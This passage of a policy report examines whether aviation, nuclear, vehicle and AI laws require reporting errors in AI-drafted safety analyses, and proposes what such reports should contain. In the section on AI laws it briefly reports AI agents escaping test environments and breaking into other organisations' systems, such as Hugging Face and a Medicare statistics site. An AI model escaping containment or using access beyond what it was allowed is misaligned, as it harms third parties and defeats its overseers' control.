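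One of the proposals would change defect reporting. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC announced in September that it would "clarify and update" these requirements and also reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. That wording could mean either a wider or a narrower duty to report defects. In October, the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order, on a different subject. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) explains that the rule lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from government reactor projects. That could save a lot of duplicated work, but an error in a shared analysis would reach every application that used it.

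Another proposal, from July, would let plant operators change some analysis methods without NRC review if they meet certain conditions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. If fewer reviewers see a method before operators use it, the duty to report errors afterwards matters more.

### Aircraft defects

The aviation rule, 14 CFR 21.3, combines both approaches. Under the FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a company that holds the approval for an aircraft design must report any failure or defect that has led to one of 13 listed occurrences. Once a product has left the company's quality system, the company must also report any defect in it that could lead to one. The list includes a flight-control malfunction that interferes with normal control of the aircraft, which fairly describes what MCAS did.

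The rule probably would not have exposed Boeing's assumption about pilots, though. A company must report only once it determines that a defect could cause a listed occurrence, and Boeing had determined that pilots would cope. When its test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012, the FAA had not yet approved the design, so there was no approved product to report on.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also exempts failures that the company attributes to improper maintenance or use. A manufacturer could therefore have blamed a badly calibrated sensor for the failure on the earlier Lion Air flight to Jakarta and not reported it, although that flight contradicted Boeing's assumption about pilots. A rule about analyses would need to require a report when safeguards did not work as the analysts had assumed, regardless of who caused the fault.

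Congress filled part of this gap in its December 2020 law on aircraft certification. Makers of large airliners must now give the FAA their safety assessments of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any newly discovered information or change to an analysis that would materially alter what they submitted. A maker that discovered a wrong severity rating for such a system would probably have to disclose it even if no one had been hurt, whether an engineer or an AI had written it. The law leaves the form and timing of the disclosure to the FAA.

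### Cars and AI models

Suppose that a carmaker discovers the false QM rating in the earlier example of an electric car, where an AI had assumed that a driver who is already braking will always stop in time. The cars are on the road without the software check they need, and nobody has been injured. These are the laws that might seem to apply:

| Law | Who must report | What starts the duty |
|---|---|---|
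| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | A crash |
| US vehicle recall rule | Vehicle makers | Deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models | A serious incident |
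| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) AI models | A critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of frontier AI models | Essentially the same as in California |

Only the recall rule would cover this case. If a carmaker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, which could include a missing safeguard, it has five working days to tell the US road safety regulator. The report would describe the car and the remedy, but the carmaker would not have to mention that an AI wrote the analysis. The rule would not apply if the company found the mistake before selling any cars.

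The crash-reporting order would apply only after a crash, and even then a company can omit the most important facts from its report. In its first reports on the San Francisco collision, Cruise did not disclose that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Article 73 would not apply either. A general drafting tool is probably not a high-risk system, because the Act reserves that label mainly for safety components and for listed uses such as hiring. The article also covers only serious incidents, which require harm, so an error that has harmed nobody would not count. The harm can be indirect. Draft guidance from the European Commission in September 2025 gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI's mistaken analysis. A hazard analysis that led engineers to omit a safeguard could count similarly, but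 only after an accident. The reporting duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The current debate about the other AI laws concerns more dramatic events. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, looks at cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report these breakouts. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the New York and Illinois laws will allow 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

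OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. These laws may not cover a break-in at another company, so they almost certainly don't cover a wrong entry in a hazard table.

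A lower threshold would not be enough, because the frontier AI laws put the duty to report on the model's developer, who will usually not know that an engineer found a mistake in a particular analysis. The engineer works for a carmaker or a consultancy, which has no duty under these laws.

Public databases of AI incidents have broader definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as well as harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "AI hazard" for a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and this would include a wrong safety analysis. But the database and the OECD's incident monitor both depend heavily on news reports, and a company's quiet correction of a document does not make the news. Their records can help researchers study known failures but are unlikely to reveal errors in safety analyses.

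### What a useful report would contain

A report on an analysis error should help other people find the same error in their own work. No existing rule requires all of the contents proposed below, but some of the ideas come from earlier work. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording the assumptions behind an analysis, Siddique wants assessors to ask how engineers and AI divided the work, and Part 21 already requires companies to report where else a defective component is in use.

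| Item | Entry for the electric car |
|---|---|
| Assumption contradicted | A driver who is already braking will always stop in time |
| Evidence | In trials, some ordinary drivers stopped too late |
| Tool and model version | Product, model, date, prompts and settings |
| Source documents | The list of malfunctions, the road scenarios and the company's rating rules |
| Review | Who reviewed the ratings, and whether they made their own before seeing the AI's |
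| Other systems | Every analysis that used the same tool or copied from this one |

The source documents help show where the error began. In the Idaho reactor test, the design document gave the right leak limit, so the mistake arose in drafting. If the design document had been wrong about the limit, the error could also have reached analyses that people wrote by hand, and a search limited to the AI tool would have missed those analyses.

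It is harder to find the other systems affected by a faulty analysis than those affected by a faulty part. The NRC's *Part 21 Reports*, a public log, includes a 2026 report from a Texas nuclear plant about two types of relay made after the middle of 2020. Other plants can check their shelves for those part numbers. A paragraph in a hazard analysis has no part number, and an engineer may have edited it until it no longer resembles the AI's draft. The AI supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time someone finds the mistake, so engineers could not rerun the analysis to see whether the error recurs. Companies would need to save the original output and a record of the run.

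Searching all the other analyses for the faulty assumption is much better than checking a sample of them. In this case, that means looking for every controllability rating that relies on a driver's quick reaction. Suppose a company used the same tool for 40 more analyses and four of them contain the same error. If engineers check ten at random, there is a 30% chance that they will find none of the four. Even if they check 20, the chance is about 5%, and finding one would not tell them which others contain the error. Engineers should also trace copies of the document, since a weakness can spread without a shared AI tool, as it did between the French and Welsh railway projects.

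### Cost, liability and confidentiality

Engineers correct small mistakes in analyses all the time, and a duty to report each one would overwhelm the regulator. A reporting rule modeled on the emergency cooling rule could reduce that burden. A company could promptly report any correction that raises a hazard's severity class or requires a new safeguard, and list the rest once a year. The yearly list could include mistakes that reviewers caught in drafts, which would help researchers learn how often review succeeds.

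More seriously, a duty to report discoveries gives companies a reason not to look for errors. Part 21 requires companies to evaluate the deviations they find, but that requirement does not make them search old analyses for mistakes. Regulators would probably have to recheck some analyses themselves, which costs money and needs specialists.

Lawyers may object that a claimant could use such a report in court as a written admission. A company might then describe a wrong rating as an "update" or delay the report until it finishes its own investigation. Delay is already a problem with AI incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Part 21's interim report is a reasonable answer to delay, because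 a company can say what it is investigating before it knows the cause.

NASA's aviation reporting system encourages individuals to report by protecting them from most penalties, but giving companies the same protection could excuse one that signed an AI-drafted analysis without reading it. Lawmakers could instead bar claimants from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. This would make reporting less risky for the company while keeping it responsible for its analysis.

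Hazard analyses also contain trade secrets, and some describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A regulator could keep the full report private and publish only the mistaken assumption, the type of system and the tool's name and version, which is most of what other engineers need. The tool's supplier might object that the customer's prompts caused the error, so the notice should describe how the customer used the tool.
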